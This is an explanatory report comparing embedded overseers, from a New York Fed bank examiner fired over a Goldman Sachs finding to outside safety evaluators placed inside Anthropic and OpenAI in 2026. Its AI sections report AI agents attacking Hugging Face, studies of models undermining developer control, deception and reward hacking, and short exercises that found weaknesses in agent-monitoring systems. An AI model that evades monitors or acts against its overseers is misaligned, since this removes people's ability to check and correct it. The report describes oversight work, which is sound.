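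People had complained about her manner. In February, Kim had praised her work but told her that people thought she had "sharper elbows", and had advised her to say "definitely" only when others agreed. On the recordings she sometimes interrupts colleagues, including her bosses. A former colleague told ProPublica that her questions could be embarrassingly direct but needed asking. Beim had urged the New York Fed to hire and protect people like her. Her performance is hard to separate from her finding, because the failing Silva named was her refusal to give up a conclusion her superiors rejected.

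Segarra had expected a dispute and had recorded about 46 hours of meetings using a small device from a spy shop. ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* released excerpts in September 2014. ProPublica wrote in a follow-up that two senators had called for hearings and that Goldman was reportedly tightening its rules on employees' personal investments. Goldman declined to say whether the El Paso deal had prompted the new rules, so it is unclear whether Segarra's examination or the publicity led to them.

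By then Segarra had lost in the trial court. She had sued under a law that protects employees of banking agencies who report a possible violation of "any law or regulation". Judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed the case in April 2014. In *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014), she ruled that SR 08-08 was only advice, because it said what banks "should" do and never used "must". The law therefore did not protect Segarra for reporting that Goldman had ignored it. Nor did it protect her for refusing to alter a finding, because it covers people who provide information.

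Abrams took no position on whether Goldman had followed the guidance. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal on appeal in September 2015. *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015) covers her claims against Silva, his deputy and Kim, and calls her argument for holding them personally liable "frankly quite silly". A separate order resolved her other arguments.

The ruling left a gap in examiners' protection. The Fed had already based binding orders on SR 08-08, including one from September 2011 that required Goldman to submit a compliance plan consistent with it. Yet the letter was too weak to protect an examiner who said Goldman fell short of it. The secrecy rules also put her at a disadvantage. Early in the case, the New York Fed asked the court to remove parts of her complaint from public view because they contained confidential supervisory information.

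Goldman did not pay Segarra and could not dismiss her. It had to give her its documents, although she says getting them took months and repeated requests. The New York Fed, which employed her, rejected her finding and dismissed her. An examiner's powers belong to the agency, and she can use them only if her superiors agree. One interview study and one dismissal, both at the New York Fed, support the conclusion that authority alone does not prevent capture. They can't show how common capture is, or that supervision would work as well without legal powers.

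### Rotation, second reviews and employment limits

Regulators usually guard against capture by moving examiners before they get too comfortable at a bank. The OCC sends the lead examiner at each large bank to a different bank every five years, and the Fed has a similar rule. The FDIC also rotates the examiners in charge at large banks, but in 2024 GAO found that the FDIC had no such rule for the case managers who supervise those banks and play a key part in examinations. GAO was still urging the FDIC to adopt one in June 2026, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

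GAO argues that rotation "could limit close relationships" between case managers and bank management. That is a sensible expectation rather than a measured result, and the New York evidence gives some reason to doubt it. If capture can set in within three weeks, rotation after five years may come too late to prevent it. Silva had never worked on a resident team before he took charge of the one at Goldman, so a long posting there can't explain his caution. Rotation also has a drawback, because each new lead examiner has to learn how a very complicated bank works.

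Another remedy is to have staff outside the resident team review its findings, as the OCC does before giving a bank its final conclusions. This can catch an examiner who has grown too friendly with the bank, but it can also weaken a good finding, as Beim complained.

Segarra's finding went through two such checks, with opposite results. The specialists from other banks heard her evidence and, by her account and a colleague's, agreed with her. But Dudley told the Senate in November 2014 that a committee of senior supervisors from across the Fed had "fully vetted" the finding and concluded that Goldman did have a policy. The committee had about 20 members, and part of its job was to compare banks. Segarra never appeared before it, and the New York Fed would not say whether the committee had seen her evidence.

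A second review depends on the quality of the record it receives. In 2019 GAO criticized the OCC's documentation, and American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* reported that examination teams had to delete drafts of key documents. Those drafts could have shown whether a manager had softened a finding. By 2024 GAO found that the OCC generally followed its procedures for escalating concerns, which included recording disagreements between examiners and supervisors. A similar record at the New York Fed would have let a later investigator see what the committee had rejected, though it would not have forced the committee to accept Segarra's finding. The Fed's board responded to her case by starting two reviews of whether examiners' information was reaching senior decision-makers.

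Examiners may also be tempted to please a future employer, which limits on later employment are meant to address. Federal law bars certain senior examiners from working for a bank they have examined until a year after they leave the agency. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) describes such policies as a way to reduce the inducements banks can offer. An agency can also recheck the work of examiners who leave for a bank, but only if it knows where they are going. The FDIC had no process for finding that out in 2020, according to regreport.info's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020).

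People also move from banks to regulators. Dudley had been a partner at Goldman. Segarra had worked at three banks and had interviewed for jobs at Goldman at least three times, as Goldman pointed out in its answers to ProPublica. Her wish to work there evidently didn't stop her from writing an unfavorable finding, and her years in banking helped her recognize what Goldman's policies lacked. A complete ban on moves between banks and regulators would keep out some captured examiners but also some of the best-informed ones.

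Auditors can check whether an agency has a rotation rule or a hiring restriction and whether the agency follows it. It is much harder to find out whether such rules make examiners tougher, because examination findings are confidential and nobody knows what a different examiner would have reported.

### Changes at the Fed since 2025

Michelle Bowman became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025. That month the Fed announced that its examiners would stop considering risks to a bank's reputation, a concern Silva's team had often raised at Goldman. Later that year it told examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on processes and documentation. Segarra's finding concerned the absence of a written policy, so it would probably have had a lower priority under these instructions.

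PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026) reported that Bowman completed a reorganization of the Fed's oversight unit in June 2026. Focusing on the risks most likely to make a bank fail is defensible, since examiners' time is limited. But weak controls can be an early sign of financial trouble, and this focus may make it harder for an examiner to justify pursuing them before losses occur.

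The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 has prolonged the dispute over how supervisors use their power. The Fed's review that spring concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix problems they had already identified. Bowman commissioned another report, and in September 2026 she said that its preliminary findings supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). She ordered the report and already wanted new practices, so her reading of the early results is not independent support for the change.

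A larger restructuring followed in October. The Fed is dividing bank supervision into five regions, each under one leader, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). Having one leader per region should make it easier to tell who ignored an examiner's warning. But an examiner who disagrees with that leader may have fewer other managers to turn to.

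## Outside safety evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

No law required AI companies to admit resident evaluators in 2026, so Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated terms with evaluators they had chosen. Both had made nearly the same promise in September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down and asked every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage that Gyges quotes, the evaluators' job is to check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not its competitors did the same.

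Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), his pledge came after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after Anthropic announced its own plan.

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which seems less demanding. Anthropic summarizes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and does not mention employee-like access. The government left the details to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House wanted the industry to police itself, although a White House official complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything".

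### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. On a Japanese news site, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team.

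Anthropic says the arrangement is meant to make it accountable for information it won't publish. Some details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and others, such as how much computing power it uses for training, are commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the conclusions, a point Boero (2026) put in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The genome project's working group had no such protection when its director blocked a planned book.

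Anthropic does not pay METR but gives it free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for when customers use their models. METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations and individuals, and some from a small contract with the European AI Office.

Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

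### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations, and Mowshowitz quotes much of what each has agreed to do:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
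- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure it is scored on.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Apollo Research argues that outsiders who test a nearly finished model arrive too late, so it asks a different question about each stage of a model's development. It asks whether training gives a model a reason to undermine control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the model, and whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it. An outsider with only the released model could attempt the second question but would be very unlikely to be able to answer the first or third.

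Goodfire's work is harder to call an outside evaluation because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that debugs a training run is badly placed to tell the public whether the run was safe.

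Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of one evaluator's terms. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. The team gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. The team can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

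If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted report. Few embedded ethicists were guaranteed a reader with that much authority, although the terms Transluce describes don't require the committee to reply or act.

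Transluce controls what its public report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more serious, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks may arise before release. If Transluce found that an internal model deceives its users, it could tell the committee but not the public.

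Apollo's restrictions apply more to what its team hears than to which models it can discuss. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that nobody had reviewed a set of test results, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish what employees say.

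OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods, and publication delays. In banking, a cooling-off period limits how soon an examiner can take a job at a bank she has examined.

### The promise of employee-like access

Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI had set them up voluntarily and chosen credible partners, but he concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

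Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to work from an approved list of employees. If any other employee contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thought outsiders needed to hear from employees because they "help you find your blind spots".

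OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

Six people with four months and a definite question may learn more than they would with unrestricted access and no plan, as the Human Practices group at Berkeley found when nobody could agree on its job. But a fixed scope prevents evaluators from following leads, and the lists and restrictions make it harder to hear of any. Goldman Sachs had to answer the New York Fed's questions, yet the examiners there still relied on the bank to volunteer things they hadn't thought to ask about.

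On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo's right to describe its working conditions did not get it more access, but the right proved useful early because readers of Apollo's eventual reports will know that a failure to find misconduct may reflect limited access.

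### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR published the first substantial assessment from inside either company on November 5. It examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. If each model helps build the next, a company could improve its models faster than outsiders or its own safety staff can check the results.

The work started on August 12, a month before Amodei's commitment, and ended on October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff time at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

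*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. For instance, METR learned when Anthropic's employees were first able to use each model, including models the company never released, which an outsider could not date from product launches. But METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies had let it use their most capable internal models. The November assessment is therefore a better test of what METR could learn from Anthropic's records, and how much of that it could publish, than of employee-like access.

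METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. The team found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about the distribution of question difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

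Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's. Progress on gradable tasks may not carry over to deciding which experiment is worth running. Anthropic's models had also begun to reach the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would exaggerate the increase.

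The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current increase. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told the team that people now tried far more ideas because AI could set up an experiment that used to take a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

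In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster work may not speed up research by the same amount, because quick experiments can all fail and researchers may still have to wait for training runs.

The most useful result may be a comparison of Anthropic's public and private estimates, which no outsider could have made. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR read a private version of the same document, in which the company was less sure. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures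 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement hid how close the company thought it was to its early warning threshold, though the statement was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

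### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information on its own authority, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's table of what it could and could not discuss, the redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its policy on scaling up models safely, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. His reason for them is plausible, because if fast progress is dangerous, publishing how one company achieved it could increase the danger. But a company would have a commercial interest in hiding such details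 even if it had no safety concerns, and readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence would really have helped other developers. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, had argued against that kind of reliance in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. She thought it was too early to talk about evaluators "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims were too vague to verify. She argued that evaluators should instead produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists, who have less to gain from faster progress than the companies' employees do, could join the debate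 over standards. The public could also tell tough evaluators from friendly ones by reading how they reached their conclusions.

Cotra said METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this standard, and she thought a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The acceleration assessment cannot meet the standard where it matters most, because careful reading cannot recover the missing measurements. Readers have to rely on METR's competence and reputation instead.

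Anthropic also affected which questions METR could answer. The original plan included a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The result would have been relevant to judging whether Anthropic's spending matches its statements about safety. METR was at least able to disclose that the check had been planned and dropped.

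### METR's independence

Gyges, a newsletter writer, had predicted in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges objected to the social ties that METR itself discloses, Anthropic's power to end the arrangement, and METR's funding and size. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, whereas Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges called the proposal a "fig leaf" and thought that METR could not even record what a company that large was doing.

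The assessment took six person-months and shows that a small team can study a specific claim in some depth. But Amodei had also asked evaluators to verify safety practices, report incidents and examine training processes, which is a lot for six people. METR does have money to grow, since its *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026.

Gyges argued that free tokens are worth millions of dollars and that refusing cash while accepting them is not independence. METR discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It says it has never taken funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of the leading companies make or direct. Some free use is hard to avoid, because evaluators must run models to test them and would otherwise have to pay the companies they are evaluating,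 but the tokens METR uses for its own engineering are closer to a gift.

Gyges also traced an indirect connection between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient once funded the organization from which METR separated, and it paid for a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had expected the RAND money to reach METR but conceded that this was impossible to prove. METR has many varied supporters, so it could probably survive losing any one of them. The connection is a better reason to ask for full disclosure than to dismiss METR's findings.

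Personal ties are harder to remove. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. During the acceleration assessment, a member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this conflict and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who did not share it.

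AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluate models. Bank regulators hire former bankers for similar reasons. But METR's staff do not face the formal limits on later employment that federal law places on some senior bank examiners. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict of interest into account, but it does not remove the conflict.

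The record so far is some evidence against the prediction that METR would be too polite to its host. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that a staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a substantial acceleration in research. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR a private version of its next report and extensive other data, and later gave it desks. By November, METR had not lost its access over bad reviews, though the reviews had not done Anthropic much harm either. METR notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

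Gyges's comparison with banking is right about the law, since Anthropic can send its evaluators home while a bank cannot do the same to its examiners. Gyges also doubted that "capture" was the right word for METR's position, because METR had never been a regulator and had no authority to lose. METR's influence depends on its right to publish and on the embarrassment a company would suffer if it threw its evaluators out. That embarrassment probably protects METR more in the months after a highly public promise than it will in a few years.

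### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

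The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

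The two accounts can overlap. Korbak may have been doing his job and still have sent METR something that a policy told him not to send, in which case the dispute is about whether the policy was reasonable and the punishment proportionate. Outsiders cannot settle that without seeing the messages and the rules. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, which could otherwise leak through evaluators with deep access.

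Whoever is right, an engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs, one of them reportedly over messages to an evaluator, has good reason to say less to the next evaluator she meets. The approved lists that OpenAI introduced a month later could reassure her that a conversation is permitted, but they also make it clear that the company knows whom the evaluators are talking to.

### Changes so far

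The clearest effect on how either company works came from short visits before the residencies began. In March 2026, METR reported that a member of its staff had spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and had found several new ones. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, each supplied one person for a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, and they also found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. If the company is right, two people in three weeks produced a more definite change than many embedded ethicists could show after years, though they were looking for faults that OpenAI already wanted to fix.

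Before November, the public relied on Anthropic's word that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The acceleration assessment provides an outside estimate with a range, an explanation of how METR reached it, and a list of what is missing. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to using AI to build more powerful models without human involvement, and that some people have called for new regulation of the practice. No government has yet adopted a rule because of the assessment.

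Neither company has reported stopping or delaying a model because a resident evaluator objected. Cotra noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their training to improve safety. But they did so after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, which are enough to explain the decision. The evaluators cannot require a delay. When METR concluded that Anthropic's July models might have crossed an early warning threshold, it could only publish that view, which it did on November 5, almost four months after the date of the models.

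OpenAI's pilots have had little time to change anything. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start in early December. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access, but they have not settled the details.

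## Which design features went with influence

The resident evaluators at AI companies have worked under their present terms for only weeks, so most of the evidence on which terms matter must come from the older programs. The table compares the main arrangements. Its last column gives the most far-reaching effect for which there is reasonable evidence, even where others besides the critics contributed to it.

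| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints and dismisses | Who sets the questions | What the critic can see | What the critic can publish | Who must respond | Highest level of influence documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome working group, 1989–97 | NIH and the Department of Energy, from administrative budgets | The genome center's director | The group, within limits the director set | What staff chose to share | Statements the director could delay | Nobody | Outside rules: job applicants and genetic testing |
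| ELSI grantees | NIH, from a share fixed by law | Universities; peer reviewers rate the grants | Mostly the scholars | Mostly published work | Everything | Nobody | Outside rules: evidence in the gene patent case |
| Ethicists in the hemochromatosis study | NIH, by contract | The study and its funder | The funder, in advance | The study's data | Papers the funders approved | Nobody | Outside rules, on weak evidence: screening guidelines |
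| Human Practices, Berkeley | NSF, through the center | The center, under pressure from NSF | The group | Meetings and laboratories | Nearly everything | Nobody | None on the science |
| Sheffield sociologists | A research council, through a joint grant | The senior sociologist | Mostly the sociologists | Meetings, laboratories, industry days | Criticism of their own project | Nobody | How the work is done: roles on a student team |
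| Laboratory visitors (STIR) | An outside grant | Their own project, if the laboratory agrees | Visitor and researcher together | Day-to-day decisions | Case studies | Nobody | How the work is done: materials, safety, sometimes what to test |
| Social scientist at Cornell | The facility | The facility | The facility | Staff meetings and the cleanroom | Her own account, years later | Nobody | None |
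| Human Brain Project ethicists | The EU, through the project | The project | The ethics team | Laboratories and yearly self-assessments | Public opinions | Governing boards, which could decline | How the work is done: data protection, yearly reviews |
| Bank examiners | Their agency, sometimes from bank fees | Their agency | Their agency | Any record they ask for | Almost nothing | The bank, if the agency adopts the finding | How the work is done, by binding order |
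| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives tokens | METR, but Anthropic can end access | Both | Internal records and staff | Conclusions, less whatever evidence Anthropic redacts | Nobody | None confirmed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | Both, in advance | Selected models and tests | Results on released models | Nobody, though a board committee gets the full report | Too early to tell |

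A program could have influence at one level without having it at another. ELSI grantees helped change rules outside the genome project but had little say in what happened inside it, while the laboratory visitors influenced work inside the laboratories but did little to change rules outside them.

No row in the table shows critics stopping a program. Anthropic appears to have recently paused the release of its next model, according to an MP's question to the British foreign secretary on November 30 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Neither the MP nor the minister who answered linked the pause to outside evaluators, so there is no reason yet to credit METR with it.

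Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues (2015) noted in *Mapping the Integrative Field* that few people had compared programs like these, and then compared four: Human Practices, Fisher's own laboratory visits, the Toolbox Project and value sensitive design. The Toolbox Project runs workshops in which members of mixed research teams use a questionnaire to discuss their assumptions. Value sensitive design is a method for taking human values into account when designing technology, mainly software. The review sorts the four by their position, methods and aims rather than their results, and Fisher was not a neutral judge of his own program. But some of the review's distinctions help explain the table.

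### Money and appointments

Protected funding kept critics at work for longer, but it did not by itself give them influence. The genome program is the best test because Congress guaranteed its grants from 1993 but never guaranteed its working group. The grants outlasted the group, yet the group helped bring about the change in the rules on job discrimination despite its much weaker finances. After 1997, grantees had secure funding but could influence policy only through other people.

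Larger budgets did not reliably go with more influence either. The Human Brain Project probably spent more than €15 million on ethics and society, and that work mainly changed the project's procedures. Two visitors who spent three weeks at OpenAI found faults that the company says it has patched.

The source of funding mattered more when the critic and the host disagreed about the job. The Cornell facility paid its social scientist's salary and could insist on a database she thought redundant. Fisher and colleagues classify the laboratory visits as independent of the scientists in funding or accountability, and Human Practices as dependent on them. No laboratory could assign tasks to Fisher's visitors, but their independence didn't help them influence larger decisions because they had no standing to take part in them.

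Control over appointments mattered mainly in open conflict. The genome center's director could dismiss the working group's members at will, and NSF could make Rabinow's removal a condition of funding his center. The usual remedy is an outside employer, but the New York Fed, which employed Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs, fired her itself. An outside employer protects a critic only while it is willing to quarrel with the host. METR chooses its own staff, but it has acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticizes a company's redactions, so it has a reason to be selective about its criticism.

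ELSI grantees were better protected than any of these people because they had university jobs and peer-reviewed grants. That security helps explain why some of them could attack the genome project, but it doesn't explain why anyone would act on what they wrote.

### Questions, timing and technical skill

Freedom to set questions was not enough to give a program influence. Rabinow and Bennett chose their own questions at Human Practices and have no documented effect on the center's science. The ethicists in the hemochromatosis study chose almost none of theirs, and could do little more than report how patients felt about a test they had already accepted. Freedom let some critics find problems that were on nobody's list, as when ELSI grantees took up the treatment of relatives in genetic studies, but it also let them spend years on questions that nobody else at the host considered a problem.

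A fixed routine whose content could vary seems to have worked better than complete freedom. Fisher and colleagues describe Human Practices as unstructured, meaning the engagement varied from group to group. They call the laboratory visits semi-structured, because the visitor follows the same method each time but adapts it to the work at hand. The two programs also differed in ambition, so the comparison is rough.

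The effect of early access on influence is hard to test because so many of these programs formally provided it. The Human Brain Project and the Sheffield water project both included critics from the first day, but the scientists had already chosen their main lines of work. Scientists make many of their most important choices while writing a proposal, so a critic who joins on the official starting date is often too late to influence them.

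Critics' influence depended on whether they arrived before a particular decision was made. The genome project could still recruit new DNA donors in 1996 because large-scale sequencing was only beginning. The Sheffield sociologists, however, published their finding about untested assumptions after the engineers had chosen their pipes. Apollo Research makes the same argument about AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during development, and an outsider who received the finished model could not have caught the attack.

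Technical skill affected what critics could find much more than how their hosts responded. Fisher and colleagues distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, fluency in its language without that ability. Fisher's visitors were mostly social scientists and philosophers, and interactional expertise was enough to help a student settle on a cleaner catalyst. Finding a weakness in an AI company's monitoring system takes contributory expertise. But Segarra's superiors overruled her despite her extensive experience in bank compliance, and the bioengineers who took over from Rabinow reported no redesigned experiments.

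Skill probably matters most when the host can check the result. For example, if someone reports a way around an AI company's monitors, the company can test it. Rabinow had no comparable way to prove to Keasling that his worry about mail-order DNA was justified.

### Publication and the duty to respond

In the table, people with more access tend to have less freedom to publish. Hosts are more willing to share confidential information with people who will keep it confidential. ELSI grantees could publish anything but mostly saw what the public saw, while bank examiners can demand almost any record but can publish almost nothing.

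METR has tried to get both in its work inside AI companies, with more success on some subjects than on others. In the spring of 2026, it studied the danger that AI agents might act against the companies using them, with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and redactions removed most of its best evidence. The difference in subject probably explains much of this, since a description of fast research is more useful to a competitor than a list of other companies' misbehaving agents.

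Publication alone rarely changed a host. The Berkeley and Sheffield groups both published detailed criticism of their own projects, but there is no sign that the scientists altered an experiment in response. Published work had more effect when it reached an official who needed it. For example, the research on gene patents reached the Supreme Court case through an advisory committee's report.

The most direct evidence is for a duty to respond. The Human Brain Project's governing boards had to decide what to do about the opinion on dual use, and one of them promptly set up a group to implement it. But the boards could comply by acting only on the recommendations that required little of the scientists.

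Banks have the strongest duty to respond, but only the agency can invoke it. Segarra's conclusion about Goldman never became a formal demand, which is the clearest evidence that a host's duty to respond does little to help a critic who cannot invoke it.

Repeated public review may have part of the same effect without a formal duty. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report in May, then issued an updated review in which it anticipated that Anthropic would revise the public version. It promised a further review if the revision materially affected its opinions. A company that knows the same reviewer will read its next version has some reason to address objections to the last one, though it would lose that reason if it ended the reviews.

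### Allies outside the program

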